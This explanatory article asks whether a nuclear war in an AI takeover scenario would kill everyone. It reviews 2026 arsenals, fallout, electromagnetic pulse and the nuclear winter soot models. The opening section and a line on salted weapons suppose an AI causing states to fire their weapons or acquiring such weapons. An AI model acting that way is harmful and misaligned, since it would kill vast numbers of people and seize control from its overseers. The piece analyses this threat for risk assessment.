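# Nuclear war in AI takeover scenarios: human extinction or the collapse of civilisation

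## What do AI takeover scenarios need to know about nuclear war?

Some accounts of how artificial intelligence could destroy humanity include a nuclear war. In the simplest version, an AI system causes nuclear-armed states to fire their weapons at one another, and the writer has to say whether that would kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, judged in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. Whether he is right depends mainly on nuclear winter, the years of cold, darkness and reduced rain that could follow if burning cities sent enough soot high into the atmosphere. Published models of nuclear winter disagree widely.

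A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. In an AI takeover, AI systems take decisive control of the world from humans. This could happen without any deaths, and a war could kill billions of people without giving an AI any control.

Human extinction means the death of every human. Civilisational collapse means that the world loses industry, large-scale government and most trade, but some people survive. The collapse is unrecoverable if the survivors and their descendants never regain an advanced civilisation. "Existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It therefore includes an unrecoverable collapse, but not one that people recover from after a few centuries.

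### Ninety percent and everyone

If a war and its aftermath killed 90 percent of the world's roughly 8 billion people, about 800 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in the middle of the eighteenth century. If they killed 99 percent, about 80 million would remain. Vermeer calculates that even an imagined disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species.

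The claim that the war kills everyone needs different evidence from the claim that it kills nearly everyone. To show that nearly everyone dies, a researcher has to know what happens in typical places, including how far the average harvest falls and how long stored food lasts. Extinction depends on what happens in the luckiest places, because a single region that keeps farming or fishing is enough to make the claim false. A model could show most of the world's countries starving without establishing whether humans would go extinct.

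A takeover scenario can end with a nuclear war if the war causes human extinction. If civilisation collapses but 800 million people survive, the writer still has to explain what the AI does about them or how they respond to it.

### The arsenals in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimated that there were 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use. Nearly all the others were retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 warheads were deployed, which means they were kept with missiles and aircraft rather than in central storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on ballistic missiles on high alert.

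Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, an online tally that now carries figures for 2026, divide the total by country:

| Country | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
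| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

These are estimates, and some are much firmer than others, because most nuclear-armed states publish next to nothing about their stockpiles.

The possible size of a nuclear war depends on which warheads are counted. Vermeer's thought experiment uses all of the roughly 12,000 warheads, including those in storage and those awaiting dismantlement, so it is an upper bound. A war that broke out at short notice would draw first on the 4,000 deployed warheads. A war that involved neither Russia nor the United States could use at most about 1,650 stockpiled warheads, even if all seven other nuclear-armed states fought in it.

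The number of deployed warheads may also rise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic (broadly, long-range) weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 launchers, and to own up to 800 launchers in all. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes this as the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped these weapons. The federation estimates that the deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded their missiles and bombers to capacity, though it considers full loading highly unlikely.

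Neither government has announced such a build-up. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States let the treaty expire without formally replying, and that Donald Trump called for a new, "modernized" treaty. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told his parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did. No inspections back this promise. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 and stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind.

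No agreement had replaced New START by late November 2026. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, repeated the old statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A day later, in Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said there were no grounds for expecting a formal dialogue with the United States, with or without China. Some Cold War measures against accidents and misreadings still operate between Washington and Moscow, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, but they do not limit the number of weapons.

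### From detonations to famine

Blast, heat and radiation would kill people in and near the targets, and fallout would kill others downwind. The resulting fires could also indirectly harm people on the far side of the world.

The heat from a nuclear explosion can set a city alight over a wide area. If the separate fires merge, they may become a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising hot air draws in strong winds from all sides. The part of the smoke that matters most for the climate is soot, also called black carbon, which is made of fine particles of carbon. Because soot is dark, it absorbs sunlight that would otherwise have warmed the ground.

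The harm soot does depends on how high it rises. In the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow wash most soot out within days or weeks. The next layer up is the stratosphere, which starts at roughly 8 kilometres near the poles and 17 kilometres over the tropics. It is dry and no rain falls there, so soot can stay for years while winds carry it around the globe. A strong enough fire may push some smoke directly into the stratosphere. Smoke that stops a few kilometres short may still get there through self-lofting, in which sunlight warms the soot, the soot warms the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries the soot with it.

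Amounts here are given in teragrams (Tg). One teragram is a million tonnes, about the weight of a cube of water 100 metres on each side.

Enough soot in the stratosphere reduces the sunlight reaching the surface. Temperatures fall, and so does rainfall, because a cooler surface gives off less water vapour. Crops then fail from frost, from lack of light or water, or because the growing season is too short for them to ripen. Crop failure leads to famine if people cannot make up the shortfall from stores, livestock, fishing, trade or different crops. The final questions are who survives and whether they can rebuild.

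The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, follows much the same sequence, from how states use the weapons to the effects on health and society. It does not cover extinction or permanent collapse. Its committee warned that uncertainty grows at each step because the error in one result passes into the next, a problem that applies to every estimate of this kind. Little direct evidence is available to correct these errors. Only Hiroshima and Nagasaki have suffered nuclear attack, so the committee relied on wildfires, volcanic eruptions and past famines as partial stand-ins.

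Researchers often start with an assumed quantity of soot in the stratosphere and calculate the effects on climate and harvests from there. This is reasonable, but readers can easily mistake the assumed quantity for a prediction. Someone can accept that a given mass of soot would ruin harvests for years and still doubt that a war would put that much in the stratosphere. Much of the dispute between the modern research groups is about how much soot would get there.

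### Where the idea of nuclear winter came from

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published a paper in *Ambio* on how a large nuclear war would affect the atmosphere, and found that smoke would be an important part of the effect. According to the National Academies' summary, the paper estimated that fires burning for two months in forests and other wild land would put 200 to 400 Tg of particles over half of the Northern Hemisphere. This would cut summer sunlight at noon by a factor of 2 to 150, a range wide enough to suggest that the calculation was rough.

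A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan extended the work to burning cities. Their study, published in *Science*, is known as TTAPS after their initials. Its main case was a war of 5,000 megatons (one megaton is the explosive energy of a million tonnes of TNT). The war produced about 225 Tg of smoke, a little over half of it from urban and suburban fires and about a third from wildfires. Black carbon made up 30 percent of the smoke, or nearly 70 Tg. This conversion helps when comparing studies, because older ones tend to report total smoke and newer ones soot alone. Only about 5 percent of the smoke rose directly into the stratosphere.

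In the model, land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell to about −23 °C, a drop of some 35 °C in the continental interiors, though the oceans might reduce this drop by 30 percent. Soviet scientists published their own modelling study the same year.

Larger assessments after TTAPS predicted much less cooling, though still enough to destroy crops in the field if it came in summer. In 1985 the US National Research Council considered a bigger war, of 6,500 megatons, and estimated that it would produce 180 Tg of smoke, with a range of 20 to 650 Tg across all its scenarios. Temperatures would fall by 10 to 20 °C, reaching their lowest point 10 to 25 days after the war. An international assessment published in 1986 gave similar figures.

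Interest then faded, probably in part because of the milder results but more because the Cold War ended. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, and according to Kristensen and colleagues, the great majority of the decline since then happened in the 1990s. As the stockpiles shrank, a war of 5,000 megatons must have seemed less and less plausible.

In 2007, Toon, Turco, Alan Robock and others revived the subject by studying a far smaller war. They supposed that 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, exploded over crowded cities in two countries, and argued that even this could disturb the world's climate for years. The number of nuclear-armed states had grown since the early 1980s, which made a regional war easier to imagine, and climate models had improved. The newer work also followed soot in the stratosphere over a decade, while much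 of the attention in the 1980s had gone to darkness and cold in the first weeks after an enormous war.

In 2018, other modellers disputed how much soot such a war would send that high. The contradictions were one reason Congress called, in its defence legislation for fiscal 2021, for the review that the National Academies published in 2025. The review committee ran no models of its own and did not link specific wars to specific outcomes, so it could not determine which side was right. A United Nations panel of scientists is now updating the assessment, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

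## Could the explosions and fallout alone kill everyone?

The blast, fire and radiation from existing nuclear weapons could kill an enormous number of people, but they could cover only a small part of the land where people live. Rough arithmetic shows this, even with assumptions that exaggerate the weapons' reach.

### Blast and fire

Most warheads on long-range missiles yield between about 100 and 800 kilotons. A 300-kiloton warhead, taken here as typical, has twenty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. If it exploded high over a city, it would knock down most houses out to nearly 5 kilometres. In clear weather, it would also start fires and severely burn people in the open out to about 7 kilometres.

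If everyone within 7 kilometres of an explosion died and everyone further away lived, each warhead would have a lethal area of about 150 square kilometres. In reality, some people inside the circle would survive in strong buildings, and some outside it would die as the fires spread. The burst of radiation in the first minute would not enlarge the circle, because blast and heat from large weapons generally kill at greater distances (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, *Radiological Dose Assessments*, a chapter in the international assessment of 1986).

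The total lethal area in the table is 150 square kilometres multiplied by the number of warheads, assuming that every warhead works and that no two lethal areas overlap. The table uses about 105 million square kilometres for the world's habitable land (all land except ice, desert and bare rock) and about 48 million for its farmland, most of which is pasture.

| Warheads used | Lethal area | Share of habitable land | Share of farmland, if every warhead fell on farmland |
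|---|---|---|---|
| 4,012 (deployed) | 0.6 million km² | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 9,745 (military stockpiles) | 1.5 million km² | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 12,187 (all) | 1.8 million km² | 1.7% | 3.8% |

Doubling the lethal area of each warhead would still leave more than 96 percent of habitable land outside those areas. Covering all habitable land would take about 700,000 warheads, ten times as many as existed at the 1986 peak. A future arms race could conceivably produce that many, but no state has come close.

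A real attack would also cover less than the table suggests, because lethal areas overlap. Two warheads that explode 7 kilometres apart cover about 240 square kilometres together, not 300. Two warheads on the same target cover no more area than one, and military planners have reasons to use two. In the main scenario of Pittock and colleagues, every missile silo receives both an air burst and a ground burst.

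The more densely warheads fall, the more their lethal areas overlap. If N warheads, each with lethal area *a*, fall at random on a region of area *A*, they cover a share of roughly 1 − e^(−N*a*/*A*). For example, a thousand warheads with lethal areas of 150 square kilometres each could cover a region of 150,000 square kilometres if none overlapped, but at random they would cover only 63 percent of it. A second thousand would raise this to 86 percent.

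The share of people killed could be far higher than the share of land hit, because people are concentrated in cities. The world's built-up land covers roughly a million square kilometres, which is less than the combined lethal area of all warheads. A perfectly aimed attack with the whole world's arsenal could therefore destroy most cities, but well over a billion people live in villages and open country. In a war between states, many cities would also not be attacked. *No Place to Hide*, a study of how different regions would fare in global catastrophes, places the greatest direct danger in the nuclear-armed states, their opponents and their allies, and considers many remote islands unlikely targets.

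### Fallout near the explosions

Fallout could kill people well outside the areas hit by blast and fire. The main public source of detailed estimates for a large war is still work from the 1980s, because the National Academies' 2025 review did not cover fallout.

When a weapon explodes at or near the ground, the fireball sucks up soil and debris, which mix with the radioactive products of the explosion. The larger particles fall back within a day, mostly downwind, as local fallout. They carry about half the radioactivity from a ground burst, and the rest stays on finer particles that travel much further. If a large warhead explodes high enough that its fireball does not touch the ground, it produces almost no local fallout, and nearly all its radioactivity ends up on the finer particles.

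For each warhead, an attacker has to choose between an air burst, which spreads blast and fire over the widest area, and a ground burst, which produces deadly local fallout.

Fresh fallout is intensely radioactive but weakens quickly. Pittock and colleagues use a rule of thumb from *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), the US government's handbook on the subject. Under this rule, for the first six months, the dose rate falls about tenfold each time the number of hours since the explosion grows sevenfold. The rate after *t* hours is roughly the rate at one hour multiplied by *t*^(−1.2).

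Suppose the radiation rate from fallout is 1,000 rads an hour one hour after the explosion (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). It falls to 100 rads an hour after 7 hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. A person who stood in the open from the first hour would receive about 2,700 rads by the end of the second day, but only about 750 more over the next twelve days.

Pittock and colleagues estimate that a dose of about 450 rads within two days, or 600 over several weeks, is lethal. Smaller doses would kill some people, especially those who were injured or had no medical care. About 200 rads in two days would make people seriously ill.

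Shelter reduces the dose by putting heavy material between people and the fallout. Spending part of the day indoors, as people normally do, cuts the dose by a factor of two or three. A basement cuts it by a factor of 10 to 20, and a purpose-built shelter by a factor of 10 to 10,000. In the example, a basement that cut the dose tenfold would lower it from 2,700 rads to 270, which most people would probably survive.

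Pittock and colleagues calculated that fallout from a one-megaton ground burst would be lethal over about 1,300 square kilometres for people in the open, and about 130 for people in a basement that cuts the dose tenfold. Much of the radioactive material decays in the air or drifts away, and the rest lands unevenly. If all of it could settle evenly after one hour, the lethal area would be some 50,000 square kilometres, and about a hundred such weapons could cover Europe. Calculations of this kind may be one source of the belief that fallout would kill everyone. All these figures assume that the whole yield comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Large weapons typically get about half their yield from fusion, which reduces the 1,300 to about 720.

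Pittock and colleagues estimated that in a war with a total of 2,500 megatons of ground bursts, fallout would be lethal to unsheltered people on about 7 percent of the land in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. They warned that the figure could be wrong by a factor of several. One reason is that radiation doses add up, so two fallout plumes that are each too weak to kill can be lethal where they overlap. Overlapping blasts, by contrast, waste some of their lethal area.

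In *Radioactive Fallout*, Shapiro, Harvey and Peterson (1986) describe an especially severe case in which one-megaton ground bursts hit about 1,000 American population centres. About 20 percent of the country would receive at least 500 rads within a week, three times the area calculated without overlapping fallout. Almost all of the north-east would receive that dose, but only a few percent of the Great Plains would.

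The same numbers give a deliberately high estimate for today's weapons. At 300 kilotons each, all the world's warheads total about 3,700 megatons. Suppose that every warhead explodes on the ground, that all the yield comes from fission, that the lethal area grows in proportion to the yield, and that overlap triples that area. About 14 million square kilometres, or 14 percent of habitable land, would then be lethal, but only to people who took no shelter. The figure for any plausible war would be much lower.

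### Fallout across the world

The finer fallout particles travel around the world. Like soot, they come down from the lowest layer of the atmosphere within weeks but stay much longer in the stratosphere, where most of their radioactivity decays before they land.

For wars of 5,000 to 5,300 megatons, Pittock and colleagues estimated average doses from distant fallout of 10 to 20 rads in the Northern Hemisphere and 0.5 to 1 rad in the Southern Hemisphere. These are fifty-year totals for people who never go indoors. Natural sources give people roughly 10 rads over the same period. The worst-affected latitudes, between 30 and 50 degrees north, would receive 20 to 60 rads, and the worst areas within them would get six to eight times the hemisphere's average. Contaminated food could roughly double these doses, though that estimate is very uncertain.

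Modern arsenals could produce worse fallout per megaton because their warheads are smaller. Smaller explosions leave more radioactivity low in the atmosphere, where rain brings it down while it is still highly radioactive. When Pittock and colleagues divided the same 5,300 megatons among about 13,000 warheads instead of 6,000, the dose in the worst-affected latitudes rose from 33 to 64 rads.

Doses of this size would cause many cancers. By the usual rule in radiation protection, 20 rads would eventually kill about one person in a hundred. Across billions of people, that means tens of millions of deaths, but they would be spread over decades, and most people would still live long enough to have children.

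Past nuclear tests provide partial evidence on whether fallout could kill everyone. Philippe (2026), in *Modeling Nuclear Weapon Effects from Trinity to Nuclear War*, counts more than 500 atmospheric tests, which exposed people worldwide to fallout. Humanity survived them, but they were spread over decades, and many used very large weapons that threw most of their radioactivity into the stratosphere. Simply scaling up from the tests would therefore underestimate the doses from a war.

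In 2026 Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues at the University of Exeter published a simulation in *npj Clean Air* of a war on the border of Russia and Ukraine with 100 nuclear weapons of 15 kilotons each. They took their figure of 5 Tg of soot from earlier work on a war between India and Pakistan and did not calculate how much material would burn in Eastern Europe, according to *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины* on the Russian news site Rambler. They used a British climate model to follow the soot and the radioactive material attached to it. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C on average in the first year, and the climate took about six years to recover.

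Fallout from a nuclear war on the Ukraine-Russia border would spread worldwide, but the doses reported for distant countries do not support the alarm in some accounts. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* says that about 40 percent of the long-lived radioactive material would eventually come down in the Southern Hemisphere, and presents this as evidence that fallout from a regional war would become a global problem. Piacente's *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* describes the fallout as a worldwide threat to health and food. Rambler reports that radiation would reach dangerous levels only in the war zone, during the first 48 hours, and that the highest accumulated dose in distant countries would be 0.9 millisieverts (about 0.09 rads), roughly what people receive from natural sources in four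 or five months.

The simulated war had a total yield of only 1.5 megatons, so its doses have to be scaled up to estimate those from a large war. Multiplying them by about 2,400, to match the world's whole arsenal, gives roughly 200 rads in the worst-affected distant country, or 100 if half the yield comes from fusion. This extrapolation is crude because larger weapons send their debris to different heights, but the result is close to the 1986 estimates for the worst areas. The dose would also build up far too slowly to kill the way 450 rads received in two days would.

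### Electromagnetic pulse and the loss of power

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics and cause surges in power lines. An explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres has a direct line of sight to the ground for about 2,200 kilometres in every direction. A few dozen such explosions could in principle expose every inhabited place to some pulse, but it is uncertain how much equipment would fail.

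The pulse would kill people only indirectly, by cutting off the electricity that water pumps, hospitals, refrigeration and food deliveries depend on. Power and water systems could also fail without a pulse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring them down far beyond the blast zones. A failure lasting months could kill a great many people in a large city.

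The loss of electricity would not kill everyone, because hundreds of millions of people already live without it at home, and many of them grow much of their own food. They would suffer from the loss of fuel, fertiliser and medicine, but they could still farm.

### Reactors and salted weapons

Attacks on nuclear power stations could make the fallout worse. A reactor and the spent fuel stored beside it contain more long-lived radioactive material than a single warhead produces. Pittock and colleagues considered an extreme case in which a war released the radioactivity from every reactor into the air, though some researchers thought releases on this scale highly improbable. Even then, the reactors would add relatively little to the radiation in the first week, when fallout is most deadly. After a year or more they could contribute more than the weapons, but by then the dose rates would be orders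 of magnitude below those of the first two days.

The harm would still be serious, and land could stay contaminated for decades. The places affected would depend on the weather. Sharifi, Dinparastisaleh and colleagues (2022) found in *Health effects of radioactive contaminated dust* that the extent and direction of contamination from a wartime reactor accident in Ukraine would depend on when the accident happened.

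States could also build "salted" weapons, designed to produce more long-lasting fallout. Two weeks in a basement would then give much less protection. However, long-lived material releases its radiation slowly, so an attacker would need a lot of it to produce a lethal dose, and it would have to reach every inhabited region. No state has acknowledged having such weapons, so an AI that wanted them would probably have to get them built.

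### The remaining danger

The only known way a nuclear war could threaten people everywhere, including in countries that no warhead hit, is by changing the climate. Smoke from the fires would cool the surface and damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, found that a small war in the tropics could destroy more ozone than a larger one further from the equator.

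## How do the Rutgers and Colorado models get from burning cities to years of winter?

Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Brian Toon of the University of Colorado have led much of the modern research that predicts severe nuclear winters. In their groups' simulations, a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons cools the world by about 1.25 °C. A war with 4,400 larger weapons cools it by about 9 °C and brings midsummer frost to Iowa. Modellers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, among others, think that far less smoke would climb high enough to do this. Robock maintains that nuclear winter is a danger in *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, a web page he was still updating in 2026.

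The researchers first estimate how much soot a war would produce, using a formula simple enough to work out by hand. They then put that soot into a climate model, a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, and run it forward ten years or more.

### The soot formula

In simplified form, the formula for one explosion multiplies five quantities:

M = A × F × Q × S × R

M is the mass of soot left in the air after the first rain. A is the area burned, F the fuel load (the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area), Q the fraction of that fuel that burns, S the soot produced per unit of fuel burned, and R the share of the soot that early rain does not wash out. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) gives the full version, which adds up the soot from each square kilometre and each type of fuel. It also includes a term for differences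 between countries in fuel per person, but the paper sets this to 1, meaning no difference.

The models calculate the burned area by scaling from Hiroshima, where a 15-kiloton bomb burned about 13 square kilometres, on the assumption that the area grows in proportion to the yield. A 100-kiloton weapon would then burn 86.6 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 5.25 kilometres. The actual area would vary between cities. For example, the Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima one but destroyed a smaller area, probably because the part of Nagasaki it hit lies in a valley.

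They estimate the fuel load from the number of people living in the area. Each person adds 11 tonnes, which covers burnable material in homes, workplaces, schools, shops and petrol stations. Each square kilometre adds another 8,000 tonnes however many people live there. With P people per square kilometre, the fuel load in tonnes per square kilometre is 11P + 8,000. (Ten thousand tonnes per square kilometre equals 1 gram per square centimetre, the more usual unit.)

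The rule fits dense cities better than suburbs. For the part of Hamburg that burned in the Second World War, where about 20,000 people lived per square kilometre, it gives 23 grams of fuel per square centimetre, within the range of historical estimates, 12 to 47. For San Jose in California, with about 1,300 people per square kilometre, it gives 2.2, but a survey found only 1.34. In *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India portend regional and global catastrophe*, Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) described only the 11 tonnes per person, which gives 1.4 for San Jose, closer to the survey figure.

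Toon and colleagues set the fraction burned at 1, meaning that everything burnable in the area burns. They acknowledge that this is an upper limit, but point out that the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg consumed nearly everything. The true fraction could be lower because fuel buried under rubble might not burn. A 15-kiloton air burst could flatten even reinforced concrete over about 14 percent of the burned area, probably including the most heavily built-up districts. They suggest that 20 percent or more of the fuel could be buried, but leave this out of the calculation because they have no good way to measure it. Some fires would also spread across a city with the wind instead of merging into a firestorm. For these, they assume that half the fuel in the original area burns and that fuel burned as the fire spreads makes up the difference.

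They assume that each tonne of burned fuel produces 20 kilograms of soot, so S is 0.02. This is an average over different materials. Oil and plastics make much sootier smoke than wood, and Toon and colleagues use a figure about 50 times higher than the one for a typical forest fire.

Finally, the hot air rising from a large fire carries moisture up, which can condense and fall as "black rain", taking soot with it. The modellers assume that this removes 20 percent of the soot, so R is 0.8. They base the figure on limited observations of clouds that form over fires.

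The last three terms multiply to 1 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, or 16 kilograms of soot for every tonne of fuel in the burned area. Because the formula multiplies its terms, several moderate errors in the same direction compound into a large one. If only 60 percent of the fuel burned, each tonne burned gave 10 kilograms of soot, and rain removed half of the soot, the result would be 3 kilograms, less than a fifth as much.

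### A hundred small weapons and 4,400 larger ones

Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts and acts*, described the small war that revived the subject, fought with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. If each weapon hits a district as crowded as wartime Hamburg, the fuel load is 228,000 tonnes per square kilometre, so 13 square kilometres contain about 3 million tonnes of fuel. At 0.016 tonnes of soot per tonne of fuel, each weapon produces 47,000 tonnes of soot, and all 100 produce 4.7 Tg.

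The published totals are close to this. Toon and colleagues got 6.6 Tg in 2008 by using a population map to find the most crowded targets. For the climate simulations, the researchers had already chosen 5 Tg, the top of a 1 to 5 Tg range.

The larger war comes from the same 2008 paper, which bases the number of warheads on a 2002 treaty limiting American and Russian deployments. The United States and Russia each use 2,200 weapons of 100 kilotons, and all 4,400 explode over populated areas, producing 180 Tg of soot. That works out to 41,000 tonnes per weapon. Producing that much soot requires about 2.6 million tonnes of fuel in each burned area, an average fuel load of only 3 grams per square centimetre.

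| | 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned by each weapon | 13 km² | 86.6 km² |
| Average fuel load | 23 g/cm² | 3 g/cm² |
| Fuel burned by each weapon | 3.0 million tonnes | 2.6 million tonnes |
| Soot from each weapon, after early rain | 47,000 tonnes | 41,000 tonnes |
| Soot per kiloton of yield | 3,200 tonnes | 410 tonnes |
| Total soot | 4.7 Tg | 180 Tg |

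Climate modellers later rounded the 180 Tg down to 150, which is equivalent to raising the share lost to early rain from 20 percent to about a third. The rounded totals of 5 and 150 Tg work out to 50,000 tonnes of soot per weapon in the small war and 34,000 in the large one.

The more powerful weapon makes less soot, even though it burns nearly seven times as much ground, because most of that ground has much less on it to burn. A 15-kiloton weapon can burn a crowded city centre and little else, while a 100-kiloton weapon also burns suburbs. The number of weapons matters too, because Toon and colleagues assumed that each country's most densely populated places would be hit first. Each additional weapon therefore falls on a less crowded place than the last. After the thousandth explosion in the United States, the remaining targets have fewer than 550 people per square kilometre.

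A few hundred weapons can therefore produce much of the soot from a far larger attack. If 2,000 weapons hit China, the first 510 would account for half the soot. A single American submarine with 144 warheads of 100 kilotons could generate about 23 Tg by attacking Chinese cities, or almost 10 Tg by attacking Russian ones. Raising the yield also brings diminishing returns. In the 2019 paper, Toon and colleagues supposed that 250 weapons hit cities in India and Pakistan. They calculated about 16 Tg of soot if each weapon had a yield of 15 kilotons and 37 Tg if each had 100, so nearly seven times the yield gave little more than twice the soot. (They expected each country to have 250 warheads by 2025, more than current estimates for either.)

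### Why the soot stays up for years

The climate simulations begin with the soot already about 9 to 13.5 kilometres above the ground. Over India and Pakistan, the soot is several kilometres below the stratosphere, which starts there at 16 to 19 kilometres. Over the United States and Russia, where the stratosphere starts lower, some of the soot may already be inside it.

The rest of the rise comes from self-lofting, which can continue well into the stratosphere as long as the sun heats the soot. Wildfire smoke has risen this way on a much smaller scale. Volcanic clouds rise far less because their sulphuric acid droplets mostly reflect sunlight and so heat up less.

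The smoke then stays there because there is no rain and little air passes between the stratosphere and the layer below, according to *Public health and nuclear winter* (2023). Height also matters, because air in the lowest part of the stratosphere can still move sideways into the lower atmosphere over the tropics, where rain would soon remove the soot. In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) found that self-lofting carried the soot well above this region, some of it to about 80 kilometres. The soot spread through most of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and began to reach the Southern Hemisphere after two weeks.

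Researchers compare how long soot lasts by the time it takes to decline to 37 percent (1/*e*) of its initial amount. This takes about a week in the lower atmosphere, and about a year for the cloud from a typical large volcanic eruption. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, found that 5 Tg of soot would take six years. The models of the 1980s gave about one year even for much larger amounts. Many of them didn't extend high enough into the atmosphere for the soot to rise as far as it would, so the simulated soot disappeared too quickly.

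Two other processes affect how long the soot stays aloft. Cold at the surface weakens the slow upward flow of air in the tropics, which drives the circulation of the stratosphere. In the 150 Tg simulation by Coupe and colleagues, vertical air movement fell by more than 80 percent for up to four years, which would tend to keep the soot aloft for longer. But soot particles also collide and stick together, and the larger clumps fall faster. Over the first two years, the average particle in that simulation grew to more than ten times its original size.

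In 2014, Michael Mills and colleagues simulated the 5 Tg war with an earlier version of the same climate model, which kept the soot particles at a fixed size. According to Coupe and colleagues, rain removed 28 percent of the soot before it reached the stratosphere, and the rest took 8.4 years to shrink to 37 percent of its initial amount. The 8.4-year figure is probably too high, because soot clears faster when particles can stick together. Coupe and colleagues got 3.5 years with 150 Tg of soot and particles that could grow. Mills and colleagues also found large ozone losses.

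### The modelled winters

In 2007, Robock and colleagues used ModelE, a climate model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, to simulate two wars, one producing 5 Tg of soot and the other 150 Tg. In 2019, Coupe and colleagues simulated the larger war again with WACCM4, a more detailed model that extends up to 140 kilometres, compared with 80 for ModelE. Toon and colleagues also used WACCM4 for their 2019 study of a war between India and Pakistan. In all of these simulations, the war starts in mid-May, just before the northern summer.

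| War and soot | Climate model | Largest loss of sunlight at the surface | Largest global cooling | Largest loss of rain and snow | Time for soot to fall to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons, 5 Tg | ModelE | about 10% | 1.25 °C | about 10% | 6 years |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons, 16–37 Tg | WACCM4 | 20–35% | 2–5 °C | 15–30% | – |
| 4,400 weapons, 150 Tg | ModelE | 60–70% | about 9 °C | 47% | 4.6 years |
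| 4,400 weapons, 150 Tg | WACCM4 | 60–70% | about 9 °C | 58% | 3.5 years |

All the figures are global averages, and the effects varied widely between places. In the 5 Tg simulation, Robock and colleagues found that much of North America and Eurasia, including most of the grain-growing regions, cooled by several degrees in the summer after the war. Growing seasons were shorter for several years, and the Asian summer monsoon brought much less rain. The world was still 0.5 °C colder after ten years. Average temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell below those of the Little Ice Age, the cool centuries before industrialisation.

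The cooling was far more severe in the 150 Tg war. Average summer temperatures in North America and Eurasia were at least 20 °C below normal for up to three years. Coupe and colleagues looked closely at two farming regions, Iowa and Ukraine. In Iowa, the temperature fell below freezing within a week of the war, and it stayed above freezing for a full day only once in the next two years. Ukraine had a milder first summer but still had frequent frosts. Nights in both places were not reliably free of frost until the third summer, when they were about 5 °C.

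The growing season, measured as the longest run of days without frost, fell below 50 days across much of the interior of the United States and most of Eastern Europe, and below 25 days everywhere in Russia. In China, only the south-east stayed above freezing in summer. In the WACCM4 simulation, the Asian summer monsoon failed for at least seven years, while some deserts, including the Sahara, had more rain than usual.

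Sunlight took about ten years to return to normal. Temperatures took longer because the oceans had cooled and sea ice had spread. About fifteen years after the war, the world was still 0.5 to 1 °C colder than before it.

Even this war would leave much more light than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Toon and colleagues estimate that the impact produced about 15,000 Tg of soot, a hundred times the war's 150 Tg. After the impact, even the ocean's surface received less than about 1 percent of its normal light, the level below which most ocean photosynthesis stops. After the war, the world as a whole would receive 30 to 40 percent of its usual sunlight in the first six months, though parts of the polar regions would receive less than 5 percent in the first summer. Plants would therefore have enough light to grow in many places, but the cold would kill most crops in the main northern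 farming regions.

### How cooling depends on the amount of soot

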